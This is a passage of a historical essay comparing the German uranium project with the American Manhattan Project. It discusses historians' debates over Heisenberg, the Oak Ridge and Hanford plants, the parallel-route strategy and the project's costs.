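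The British evidence fits the dates much better. After two American reviews had disappointed Bush, the MAUD draft arrived, and within three months he was asking the president to expand the work. Wellerstein calls the British "instrumental in prodding" the United States into serious action. The British also gave Americans more specific reasons to fear Germany. Pegram and Urey went to England that autumn and learned that German-occupied Norway was producing several kilograms of heavy water a day. Germany had also ordered paraffin made with heavy hydrogen, for which the British could think of no use outside uranium research. Smyth considered the urgency that Pegram and Urey brought home more important than the scientific data.

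It is less clear how independently the third Academy review confirmed the British findings. Smyth writes that Compton's committee never received the British report, but Fakley writes that it did. Even if Smyth is right, Lawrence, a committee member, had heard the results from Oliphant. But the Americans also had their own new and better measurements of fission in uranium-235, which were one reason Compton and Lawrence wanted a third review. The British probably hastened a conclusion the Americans were already approaching, but we can only guess by how much.

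The expansion began before Pearl Harbor, but the attack probably increased the size of the commitment. Roosevelt had told Bush to go ahead with research two months earlier, and Smyth remarks that the threat of war had already made large sums look like ordinary precautions. But every decision to build plants came after the attack, and a neutral country might well have refused to spend $500 million on an unproven weapon.

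Ord thinks some individuals may have changed the date of the bomb by a year or more. He lists Briggs and Bush among those who slowed the program, and Oliphant and Lawrence among those who sped it up. This is a little unfair to Bush, who held back while his reviewers could not promise him a weapon and moved quickly once the British did. Oliphant's effect is hard to isolate because the official MAUD report reached Conant on October 3 anyway. Ord also warns that such a list favors people whose actions are easy to observe.

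### The lost stake

Ord explains governments' hesitation more generally by comparing a bomb program to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the winner gets anything. A government that spends too little loses all the money and has no weapon. In 1941 nobody knew the order of magnitude of the cost, or whether the work would take years or decades.

The third Academy review estimated that enrichment would cost at most $100 million, but the Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee, where the Americans enriched their uranium, cost about $1.2 billion by Popp and colleagues' figures. A government that had set aside $100 million and refused to spend more would have ended up with part of a factory and no bomb. On this reasoning, a government with doubts should spend either very little or enough to finish.

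The comparison leaves out the possibility of raising the stake in steps, as Roosevelt did when he funded research first and put off the decision on production. Small sums could buy information, but the government bought hardly any in 1940 and 1941. Compton's $2 million for a usable chain reaction was less than the budget of the radar laboratory. Popp and colleagues think that good organization and funding could have shortened the early groundwork considerably. The risk of losing the money is a good explanation for the reluctance to build plants, but it explains much less about the first two years, when the sums were small and the Americans lacked an idea that took almost no money to develop.

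By late 1942 the Americans had too little time to wait for each result before paying for the next step. A year earlier, Fermi's experiments had implied that every 100 neutrons in a pile would produce only about 87 new ones, too few to keep a reaction going. He expected purer materials to help, but nobody could be certain they would help enough. The chemical company DuPont thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. On December 1, 1942, Groves nevertheless told DuPont to begin design and construction. Fermi's pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction for the first time the next day, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28. The plan called for $500 million, about a quarter of the eventual cost.

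## Germany, 1939 to 1945: a research program that never became a bomb program

German chemists discovered fission, and in 1939 the German Army opened the world's first military office for nuclear power. In March 1942, when Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got, the Army was handing its uranium research back to a civilian council. The program ended without a working reactor. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, put its workforce at fewer than 100 people and its total cost at about 10 million marks, or $2 million to $4 million depending on the exchange rate.

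Historians agree on most of what happened, but they still argue about whether the scientists tried to make a bomb and whether Germany could have built one.

### The Uranium Club

Two groups of scientists approached the German government in April 1939, according to *Piles of piles*, a survey of the wartime piles (Reed, 2020). A physicist in Göttingen wrote to the education ministry about nuclear energy, and Abraham Esau, who oversaw physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting in Berlin. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. The Army Ordnance Office, which developed the Army's weapons, gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, one of its physicists. When war broke out in September, the Ordnance Office ordered Esau's group to stop and took the uranium he had collected.

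Diebner called leading physicists to two meetings that month, and the resulting network became known as the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. The Army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director left for America after refusing to become a German citizen. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and probably the leading theorist still in Germany, joined as an adviser.

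Heisenberg worked out the theory that winter and concluded that a pile could run on natural uranium with heavy water or very pure carbon as the moderator. He also wrote that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any other. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker added that a pile would produce a new element that could also serve as an explosive. He first had the wrong element in mind, but soon corrected it to plutonium after reading an American article. By the summer of 1940 the Germans had identified both routes to a bomb in theory, while the American government had spent only a few thousand dollars.

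The Army built little organization around this research. The Ordnance Office employed about 5,000 officers and civil servants, of whom at most ten worked in Diebner's group. The other scientists stayed in their own laboratories, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and the Army limited what they could tell one another. About three quarters of their work was basic science. Popp and de Klerk found no graduate engineer in the program and only one industrial company, which processed uranium. At Leipzig, Robert Döpel carried out Heisenberg's pile experiments with his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician.

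Nobody in Germany could make plutonium to test, because in 1940 that took a cyclotron, a circular machine that accelerates particles. Nine of the 14 cyclotrons running in 1939 were in the United States, and none were in Germany, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn. Walther Bothe was building one in Heidelberg, but he got no support from the Army and could not start it until the autumn of 1944. German troops had captured a cyclotron in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris. Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany. In Paris, Wolfgang Gentner, the German physicist in charge, agreed with his French host to keep the cyclotron out of military work, and a technician made sure it was out of order whenever someone from the Uranium Club wanted to use it.

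### The Army withdraws

In the autumn of 1941 the German advance on Moscow stalled, and the Army began asking which research would produce weapons in time. On December 5, Erich Schumann, Diebner's superior, wrote to the institute directors that the uranium work needed a certain prospect of use in the foreseeable future. Popp and de Klerk put that limit at about nine months. Later that month the Army decided to cut its funding for the project and return it to the Research Council. A few weeks later, Roosevelt returned the third Academy review with his "OK".

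Diebner and his colleagues summed up the work in a long report in February 1942. They estimated that an explosive would need roughly 10 to 100 kilograms of material, according to *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), a study of Heisenberg's institute based partly on papers returned from Russian archives. They planned to build a first pile as soon as they had enough uranium and heavy water, then turn it into a practical machine, look at military uses such as powering ships, and work on an explosive. The Army concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons.

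The scientists now had to find new patrons or risk being sent to the front. Harteck and Weizsäcker had already received call-up orders, which Heisenberg and a colleague got reversed through friends in the military. In a lecture on February 26, Heisenberg told senior figures from government and industry that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "quite unimaginable effect" and that a pile could produce another explosive just as strong.

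On June 4 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and other leading officials, and was much more guarded. He said it did not seem impossible that a pile might one day lead to explosives a million times as effective as existing ones. He stressed American competition, but also that heavy water was scarce and much research remained. Speer offered to build cyclotrons as big as the American ones or bigger. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked experience with them, although Gentner had worked at Berkeley and had got the Paris machine running the previous winter. Speer concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war, but kept supporting the research as a modest project. When Heisenberg lectured on fission again in May 1943, he did not mention explosives.

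### Leipzig and Chicago

When Heisenberg met Speer, physicists in both Germany and the United States had just built a pile that gave out more neutrons than they fed into it from an outside source. At Leipzig the gain was about 1 percent. Neither pile could keep a reaction going by itself, and the Americans had far more material, as shown by these figures, mostly from Popp and colleagues.

| Pile | Date | Moderator | Uranium | Self-sustaining? |
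|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | about May 1942 | 140 kg of heavy water | 570 kg | No |
| Fermi's ninth test pile, Chicago | June or July 1942 | 32,000 kg of graphite | No figure; 3,900 kg of oxide in a Columbia pile earlier that year | No |
| Fermi's full pile, Chicago | December 1942 | 350,000 kg of graphite | 5,600 kg of metal and 36,000 kg of oxide | Yes |
| Haigerloch, southern Germany | spring 1945 | 1,400 kg of heavy water | at most about 2,500 kg of metal | No |

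Uranium is a fairer basis for comparing the piles than moderator weight, because a pile needs far less heavy water than graphite. If Fermi's summer pile held about as much uranium as the Columbia one, it had roughly six times as much as the Leipzig pile. The December pile had more than 60 times as much. Fermi's team had also planned a larger pile than it needed, since Smyth recorded that the December pile worked when it was only partly complete.

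Heisenberg told Speer that a pile of the Leipzig type would sustain a chain reaction if its diameter were three to six times as large. Even tripling the diameter would multiply the volume by 27 and require about 15 tons of uranium and 4 tons of heavy water. On June 23, 1942, fire destroyed the Leipzig pile, which Marguet describes as the first nuclear reactor accident.

The Army had decided against graphite, so the Germans depended on heavy water from occupied Norway. They divided what arrived among competing groups. At Gottow, south of Berlin, Diebner's team hung small cubes of uranium in heavy water and got better results than Heisenberg, who insisted on flat plates because they made the calculations easier. Karl Wirtz, who ran the Berlin experiments, wrote after the war that pooling the uranium and heavy water could have produced a self-sustaining pile, but Popp and de Klerk found no sign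 that anyone discussed doing so.

By March 1944 Heisenberg's institute had a staff of 55, including 18 physicists. That April the industrialist Albert Vögler, who headed the society that ran the institute, asked Heisenberg whether the experiments had brought "energy bombs" any closer. No reply survives. Bombing drove the institute to southern Germany, where the group built its last pile at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, this time with Diebner's cubes. Walker writes that the pile had almost enough uranium and heavy water to sustain a chain reaction. Safety precautions were very poor because Heisenberg wrongly believed that a pile would regulate itself.

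Reed (2019) calculates in *A note on German uranium stores* that all the uranium cubes in Germany weighed about 2.5 tons. That was less than half the weight of the uranium metal alone in Fermi's pile, built more than two years earlier.

Walker accepted a claim by the historian Rainer Karlsch that some of Diebner's scientists also built and tested a nuclear device in the last months of the war. Even by this account, the device was nothing like the American bombs and may not have produced any nuclear reactions. Popp and colleagues say the bombs Karlsch describes are physically impossible, and the American mission that searched Germany for nuclear work found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb.

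### Did the scientists try?

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the program since his first book on it in 1989, thinks the scientists did good work that looks modest only beside the Manhattan Project, and that officials made a reasonable choice when they refused to expand the program. He rejects the claims that the scientists were incompetent or secretly resisting Hitler. His 2024 book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, argues that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The German state did not try, because it never made the industrial effort a bomb needed, but the scientists did if trying means working as hard as they could with what they had.

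Popp and colleagues accept what Walker says about the state but not about the scientists. They argue that nobody in Germany ever started a bomb program, because no German physicist wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Officials had no account of how a bomb would work, how much material it would take or what it would do. Heisenberg wrote only half a page about the explosive in a 42-page paper on piles. The technical part of the February 1942 report drew on about 140 secret papers but contained nothing on plutonium or on the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, on which a uranium bomb depends. German physicists also had time to publish some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war.

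This is strong evidence that nobody worked seriously on bomb physics, but Weizsäcker at least had some idea of a bomb. In a patent application of 1940 or 1941, which Walker quotes, he described the principle of critical mass, which is to bring together enough plutonium, "for example in a bomb", that most of the neutrons cause new fissions instead of escaping. The figure of 10 to 100 kilograms in the Army's report was much closer to the truth than Frisch and Peierls's one pound, and close to the 2 to 100 kilograms in the American review of November 1941. Walker believes someone must have calculated the German figure, but he has not found the calculation.

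The Germans gave their figure without making a case for acting on it. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of the 2024 book, Reed (2025) objects to Walker's claim that nobody in Britain or America understood bomb physics comprehensively by the summer of 1942 either. Reed, who also wrote the 2026 paper with Popp, points out that the British and American reports had already covered the size of the explosion, how to set off the bomb and the danger of it going off too early.

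The missing memorandum probably explains Germany's failure to start a serious program in 1940 better than it explains the Army's withdrawal in 1942. In 1940 a short paper might have got a program going, as it did in Britain. By February 1942 German officials had heard Heisenberg describe an explosive of unimaginable power, and the Army had a plausible range for the amount of material a bomb would need. The Army still withdrew, because it needed weapons quickly and was running short of resources. A better paper would have made it clearer how large the factories had to be, which might only have confirmed the decision.

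Popp and de Klerk went further in 2023, arguing that Heisenberg, and to some extent the Army too, deliberately avoided any success that might lead politicians to demand a bomb. Their best example is an experiment Harteck planned in the spring of 1940. He borrowed 15 tons of dry ice to use as a moderator and asked for all the uranium available. A later calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tons of uranium oxide could have sustained a reaction. Diebner and Heisenberg gave him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. Heisenberg said after the war that he had opposed the experiment and had feared someone would say, "Now let's go for the atomic bomb."

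Popp and de Klerk argue that so many missed opportunities cannot be a coincidence. But scattered groups with little money, rival leaders and no deadline would miss many opportunities without meaning to. Much of the evidence about motives also comes from the scientists themselves, after a war in which they had worked for Hitler. And if Heisenberg had wanted to keep politicians from thinking about bombs, he would hardly have given his February 1942 lecture. His later caution fits Popp and de Klerk's theory better, but it also fits Esau's warning that scientists who promised a bomb and did not deliver it within two years would be lost. The 2026 paper is more careful and concludes that nobody will ever know why the physicists held back.

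In a 1998 book, Paul Lawrence Rose gave a harsher explanation. By Walker's summary, Rose saw Heisenberg as a Nazi sympathizer who failed to give Hitler a bomb only because he was arrogant and did not understand the science. Walker agrees that Heisenberg did not obstruct the work, but he rejects the charge of incompetence because the wartime papers show that the Germans understood the principles of nuclear explosives, and because the Americans made mistakes too. Even if Rose was right about Heisenberg, one man's errors would not explain why the state built no plants.

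### What the Farm Hall recordings can show

After the war the British held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and recorded them with hidden microphones. The transcripts came out in 1992. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Walker's 2024 book describes their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. Until then they had thought they were well ahead of the Americans. Heisenberg tried to work out the critical mass and got it badly wrong, which Popp and de Klerk take as proof that he had never calculated it before. He also said he had always known that a bomb could be made with uranium-235 and fast neutrons, but did not say when he had realized it.

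The recordings are good evidence of what the ten men could explain without notes in August 1945, but weaker evidence of what anyone had known in 1941. Walker attributes Heisenberg's mistakes to temporary confusion, which is possible, though a physicist who had spent years on bomb calculations would probably have remembered more of them. The recordings are very little help on motives. Once the scientists knew that the Americans had succeeded, they had a strong reason to say that they had not wanted a bomb, and Weizsäcker soon began to prepare that argument. The officials who had turned down a larger program, Speer, Schumann and Emil Leeb, the general who ran the Ordnance Office from 1940, were not in the house and so were not recorded.

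### Could an all-out effort have worked?

Popp and colleagues use the Manhattan Project's costs and dates to ask what Germany could have done. They assume Germany would have needed bombs by June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy, or by the end of that year at the latest.

They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. Harteck's first enrichment method hardly worked with uranium, and he gave it up in 1941. His centrifuges never got beyond experiments. Copying Oak Ridge would have taken a vast amount of money, skilled labor and electricity, and the plants would have been easy targets for bombers.

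They think a few plutonium bombs were barely possible if Germany had begun an all-out program by about mid-1940. A 100-megawatt pile could have made enough plutonium for one bomb in about 80 days. But first the Germans would have had to work out the theory of the bomb, study an element they could not yet make, and produce far more uranium and heavy water. They would probably also have had to put the pile and the chemical plant underground. They already knew a lot about shaped explosive charges, which would have helped with implosion.

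To judge whether Germany could afford this, Popp and colleagues compare it with the V-2, the long-range rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, which they reason burdened the German economy about as much as $2 billion burdened the American one. Their figures support this, since the rocket cost $800 million at 2.5 marks to the dollar and the German economy was a little under half the size of the American one.

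| Item | Cost in dollars | Cost in marks, at 2.5 to the dollar | Share of V-2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium research, 1939–45 | $4 million | 10 million | 0.5% |
| Hanford and Los Alamos, to the end of 1945 | $464 million | 1.16 billion | 58% |
| Oak Ridge | $1.2 billion | 3 billion | 150% |

Germany could pay for the V-2, so it could have paid for a plutonium program. Popp and colleagues slightly overstate the case against a German uranium bomb. They put Oak Ridge at three times the cost of the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it was one and a half times. Near the end of the war, Oak Ridge used close to 1 percent of American electricity. The same amount would have been about 3 percent of Germany's, a heavy but not impossible load. The stronger arguments against a uranium bomb are that Germany had no enrichment method that worked on a large scale and too little time to develop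 one under bombing.

The V-2 program helps show whether Germany could have afforded a bomb, but it is a poor guide to whether Germany could have built one. The Army had been developing rockets since the early 1930s, and much of the spending went on building more than 600 rockets a month to a finished design. The program used about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers, of whom about 20,000 died. Popp and colleagues treat 60,000 as the upper limit for a bomb program's workforce, and Hanford averaged 22,500 workers, well below that. But Hanford also needed engineers and skilled tradesmen who could build something for the first time, and prisoners working under terror could not replace them. The V-2 money also came after 1942, when Germany was desperate for new weapons. A bomb program would have needed its money in the summer of 1940, just after the defeat of France, when Germany's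 leaders thought they were winning without a bomb.

The starting date is an even bigger problem. The United States tested a plutonium bomb just over four years after American chemists showed, in May 1941, that plutonium fissions easily. Germany would have had four years between June 1940 and the Normandy landings. It would have had to commit itself about a year before anyone had tested whether plutonium fissions, then match the American pace with a smaller economy and under air attack. The supply of heavy water alone might have made this impossible. The first American heavy-water pile used 6,300 kilograms, nearly three years of Norwegian production at its best rate, and ran at a small fraction of the power needed to make plutonium for bombs.

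In 2023 Popp and de Klerk had been more optimistic. They estimated that the first few plutonium bombs might have cost only about $20 million each, because Hanford could eventually make 36 a year. Their estimate spreads the cost of the plant over bombs that Germany would not have had time to make. The 2026 paper drops the estimate and rates the chance of success as very low, which seems right.

Allied scientists could not be so sure at the time. Eugene Wigner, one of the refugees who had helped to alert Roosevelt, warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. Rudolf Peierls, who read German journals for the British, was reassured because the leading physicists were plainly busy with other things. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saw a German paper that suggested the Germans did not know something decisive for the American program, but he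 warned that it might be a deception. Walker argues that the German program mattered mainly because fear of it drove the Allies to build their own bomb. If he is right, the Americans were responding to a competitor that had stopped competing in early 1942, before they had begun to build any plants.

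## The American plants, 1942 to 1945: several routes built at once

In May 1942, a few months after the German Army gave up its uranium research, Vannevar Bush asked for a comparison of every way of making fissile material, regardless of cost. The American program had four to consider. Three enriched uranium: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge (which spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward) and Ernest Lawrence's electromagnetic method (which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply). The fourth was a pile that made plutonium. The scientists could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. In November they dropped the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking the test machines, and decided to go straight to full-scale plants for the other three.

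A company would normally test a process in the laboratory, run a pilot plant to find the faults, and only then design a factory. General Groves ran these stages at the same time and accepted that he would pay for the mistakes. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a design for the production pile. According to Gosling, Groves told them even a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue several designs if none stood out, because time was worth more than money. Much work was wasted as a result. Smyth thought a large share of the plutonium research between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never serve its original purpose.

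Work began at all the main sites between the end of 1942 and August 1943, except for S-50, which the project took up late.

| Site | Product | Construction began | First operation | People at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium | February 1943 | November 1943 | 20,000 builders; later 22,000 staff |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Partly enriched uranium | June 1943 | January 1945 | 19,600 builders |
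| S-50, Oak Ridge | Slightly enriched uranium | mid-1944 | winter of 1944–45 | — |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Plutonium samples | February 1943 | November 1943 | — |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | August 1943 | September 1944 | 45,000 in the construction camp |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bombs | around the end of 1942 | spring 1943 | 6,000 residents |

### Y-12: the electromagnetic plant

Lawrence's calutrons were vacuum tanks set between huge magnets. Workers called the oval rows of tanks racetracks. In January 1943 Groves shocked the contractors by demanding the first racetrack, with 96 tanks, by July 1, although Lawrence was still changing the tanks' design. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed at least 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

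Planners expanded the plant before any of it had run. In March they added a second stage, called Beta, to further enrich the output of the first stage, Alpha. In July Robert Oppenheimer warned from Los Alamos that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, and Groves doubled the size of the complex.

When the first racetrack started up that autumn, tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the coils. Groves shut it down on December 15 and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack did little better. By the end of February 1944 it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 percent, which contained about 24 grams of uranium-235. The original plan was for the full plant to make 100 grams a day.

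A pilot plant would probably have exposed most of these faults. Skipping it was messy and expensive, but it probably saved time. The first four Alpha racetracks were running together by April 1944, only four months late, and it would have been hard to build, test and learn from a pilot plant in four months.

The wartime labor shortage also changed who ran the machines. Only scientists had operated them at Berkeley, but the National Park Service writes that young women, many just out of high school, ran them at Oak Ridge. Y-12 did the final enrichment of the uranium in Little Boy.

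### K-25: the gaseous diffusion plant

K-25's builders knew how to put up the plant, a U-shaped complex half a mile long, but nobody could make its most important part, the barrier. This was a thin metal membrane with millions of tiny holes, and it had to survive a corrosive gas. Popp and colleagues put the construction force at just over 19,600 at its peak in April 1944, when there was still no satisfactory barrier to install. Other counts of the workforce are above 25,000.

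In late summer 1943 Groves gave up on having K-25 produce fully enriched uranium and cut the most troublesome upper part of the plant. K-25 would now enrich uranium to about 50 percent, and Lawrence's Y-12 plant would do the rest. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion since the MAUD report, were urging Groves to expand Y-12 instead.

He kept K-25 going partly because he had already spent so much on it and partly because Y-12 was in trouble too. The first uranium gas went in during January 1945, and by March the operators had fixed most of the faults, though output was still small. K-25's exact share of the uranium in Little Boy is hard to work out because the Oak Ridge plants passed material to one another, but the plant started very late for one that had first priority in 1942. Once it worked, it cost a tenth as much to run as Y-12, according to the Oak Ridge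 historian Ray Smith in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The K-25 Plant*.

### S-50, and how the plants came to work in sequence

The third enrichment plant used a method from research by the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. Philip Abelson, a Navy physicist, was developing thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes using the temperature difference between a hot surface and a cold one. Bush and Conant heard about his work in 1942 but decided it would take too long to matter.

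In late April 1944, with both big plants in difficulty, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Abelson's uranium could be raw material for Y-12. Groves's experts found that K-25's power plant, which was almost finished, could supply the steam. He gave a contractor 90 days to install 2,142 columns at Oak Ridge, when Abelson's own plant in Philadelphia had 100. (Popp and colleagues date the start of work to mid-1944, while Gosling counts the 90 days from September 27.)

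S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to only 0.86 percent, but even this small increase helped the calutrons. A calutron could process only so much uranium in a day, so feeding it uranium with a fifth more uranium-235 raised its output of uranium-235 by about a fifth. The first steps of enrichment also take a large share of the effort. Popp and colleagues calculate that getting from 0.7 percent to 3 percent takes a third of the total work.

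Ord explains that each process was most efficient over a different range of enrichment, which the Americans realized only very late in the war. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's chief aide, then drew up a complicated schedule for moving uranium between the plants and kept adjusting it as new units started up. S-50 and K-25 did the early enrichment, and the Beta racetracks at Y-12 finished it.

In 1942 the planners backed several methods in case some failed, expecting that one success would be enough. None of the methods failed completely, but each was late or weak, and Groves concluded that he would have to combine them to get enough uranium. Paying for rival plants therefore had a benefit beyond insurance against failure, because the plants' partial successes added up.

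### Hanford: from a laboratory pile to production

Hanford's three production piles stood about six miles apart on the Columbia River. Each was to use 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. DuPont built the plants that separated plutonium from used fuel about ten miles to the south, in concrete buildings 800 feet long where operators watched their work through periscopes and television monitors. The chemists had to scale up their laboratory process by a factor of about a billion. DuPont also had trouble keeping workers at such a remote site, so it interviewed more than 262,000 people and hired more than 94,000 to maintain a much smaller workforce.

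Making enough plutonium for a bomb required far more powerful piles than Enrico Fermi's in Chicago, which ran at half a watt on its first day and at 200 watts ten days later. At 200 watts, it would have needed about 110,000 years to make the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium in Fat Man. The three Hanford piles, at 250 megawatts each, could together make that much in 11 days.

| Pile | Power | Plutonium per day | Time to make 6.2 kg |
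|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, December 1942 | 200 watts | 0.00015 grams | about 110,000 years |
| Three Hanford piles together | 750 megawatts | about 560 grams | 11 days |

The nuclear reactions were the same in both places. Fermi had proved that a pile could work, but producing the material for a bomb required nearly four million times as much power, along with cooling, shielding and chemistry to handle it. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Oppenheimer telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

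The first Hanford pile started up just after midnight on September 27, 1944, and soon reached a higher power than any pile before it. After about three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. The next morning it started again by itself, climbed to the same level and fell once more.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as fission products decay. It absorbed so many neutrons that it shut down the chain reaction. Once the pile stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again. DuPont's engineers had given the pile many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought it needed, despite objections from scientists who found the company too cautious. Loading the extra tubes with uranium provided enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

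If DuPont had built only what the calculations called for, the setback would have forced it to enlarge or rebuild a pile that was already radioactive, which might have delayed the plutonium bomb past the end of the war. Spare capacity within one design protected the project in this case. A second type of pile would not necessarily have avoided the problem, since fission produces xenon whatever the moderator.

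Workers removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944, and plutonium from Hanford reached Los Alamos on February 2, 1945. The other two piles had started by the end of that month. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the test in New Mexico and for the Nagasaki bomb.

### Los Alamos: the failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. Its main plan for a plutonium bomb was Thin Man, a 17-foot gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. Seth Neddermeyer was testing implosion on a small scale, but his superiors gave it little priority until late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a faster implosion would need less plutonium.

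The first pile-made plutonium arrived in April 1944 from X-10, a pilot pile at Oak Ridge. Emilio Segrè found that its atoms were splitting by themselves five times as often as expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). A gun was therefore too slow, and the project gave up on Thin Man on July 17.

X-10 was a lucky exception to the rule about skipping pilot plants. Arthur Compton saw no reason to have a pile at Oak Ridge once Hanford had become the production site, but DuPont insisted. Without X-10, Los Alamos would have had no plutonium from a pile until February 1945, leaving about five months to find the problem and develop another bomb before the July test.

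Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month. Implosion had been a sideline of the ordnance division, but he set up one division under Robert Bacher to design the implosion bomb and another under George Kistiakowsky to develop its explosives. William Parsons, a Navy captain, concentrated on assembling and delivering the weapons. Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every civilian machinist he could find, and the Army provided technically trained soldiers. The laboratory could move so quickly partly because it had already begun the implosion calculations. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) describes work on several methods before the summer of 1944.

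On August 7 Groves gave the Army chief of staff a new timetable. He expected a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, and implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. Plutonium was so scarce that the laboratory developed a 200-ton container for the planned test. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021) explains that the container was meant to hold in the blast of the ordinary explosives so that the plutonium could be recovered.

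In the fall of 1944 the theorists estimated that the first weapon would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and by the following spring they had raised the estimate to about 5,000 tons. Fat Man produced about 20,000. Even a 1,000-ton explosion would have equaled that of more than 200 times Fat Man's weight in TNT.

### How much material there was, and when

Nearly all the fissile material came in the last few months of the war.

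| Date | Enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| February 1944 | about 200 grams so far, at 12 percent | None yet at Los Alamos |
| April 1944 | Small amounts for experiments | First samples from X-10 |
| February 1945 | Enough for experiments by about this time | First delivery from Hanford |
| May 1945 | Production rising | Larger deliveries begin |
| Mid-August 1945 | about 70 kg, enough for one bomb | Enough for three bombs, including the one tested |
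| End of 1945 | about 235 kg, enough for three or four bombs | Capacity for a bomb about every 10 days |

Almost everything Oak Ridge had made in two and a half years went into Little Boy. Its plants then made more than twice as much in the rest of 1945. On July 30 Groves expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year, most of them plutonium bombs. The date of the first bombs depended heavily on when the plants began to run properly, and a further delay of a few months would have left the project with very few weapons in August.

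### Which routes were unnecessary?

In hindsight, the Americans could have had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945 with Hanford and Los Alamos alone, without enriching uranium. They tested a plutonium bomb three weeks before they dropped the uranium one. By Ord's estimate, enrichment cost about three times as much as the plutonium route. It had produced one bomb by mid-August 1945, while the plutonium route had produced three.

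But dropping enrichment in 1942 would have been reckless. According to a history by Berkeley Lab, which Lawrence founded, he thought plutonium might be the most efficient way to a bomb. In mid-1942, however, no pile worked yet, and the planners did not know that a plutonium bomb would need implosion. When they found out in the summer of 1944, the uranium gun was the only weapon Groves could promise with any confidence.

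It would also have been unwise to drop plutonium. Ord suggests that if the scientists had foreseen the trouble with the gun, they might have found implosion too daunting and abandoned the route that worked out best. By the time they discovered the trouble, the first Hanford pile was almost complete, which made it much easier to justify carrying on.

Choosing a single enrichment method would have been just as risky, because the experts kept disagreeing about which was best. In the autumn of 1942 one committee considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method until Conant talked it out of this. A few weeks later another committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence's method could ever produce a useful amount of enriched uranium. If Groves had followed the second committee and built only K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, he would have had no enriched uranium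 from a production plant until 1945. This is probably the best argument for building several plants at once, because the project's own advisers would have picked the wrong one.

Some smaller projects turned out to be unnecessary. Wellerstein notes that the Manhattan Project built heavy water plants in case graphite proved a bad moderator, but never used the heavy water on a large scale during the war. The plants took about 1 percent of the budget, a reasonable price for protection against a graphite failure that would have stopped Hanford.

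The planners' judgment of thermal diffusion is easier to criticize. In 1942 and 1943 they asked whether it could replace the other methods, and it could not. If they had asked whether it could supplement those methods, they might have started S-50 a year earlier, although they would have needed another source of steam.

The centrifuge, the one method the Americans rejected in 1942, eventually became the best. Ord writes that small American and Soviet teams made it work after the war, using engineering techniques that already existed, and that it became about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. The wartime engineers had settled on a basic design too early and made only small changes to it. Dropping that design was sensible, since a plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines that kept breaking, but keeping a few people at work on a different design would have cost very little.

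## What the Manhattan Project cost and how large it was in the war economy

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson broke this down by site in their official history, and Wellerstein and Brookings, a Washington research institute, both reproduce their figures.

| Site or item | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
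|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories, with the X-10 pile | $27 million | 1% | 44% |
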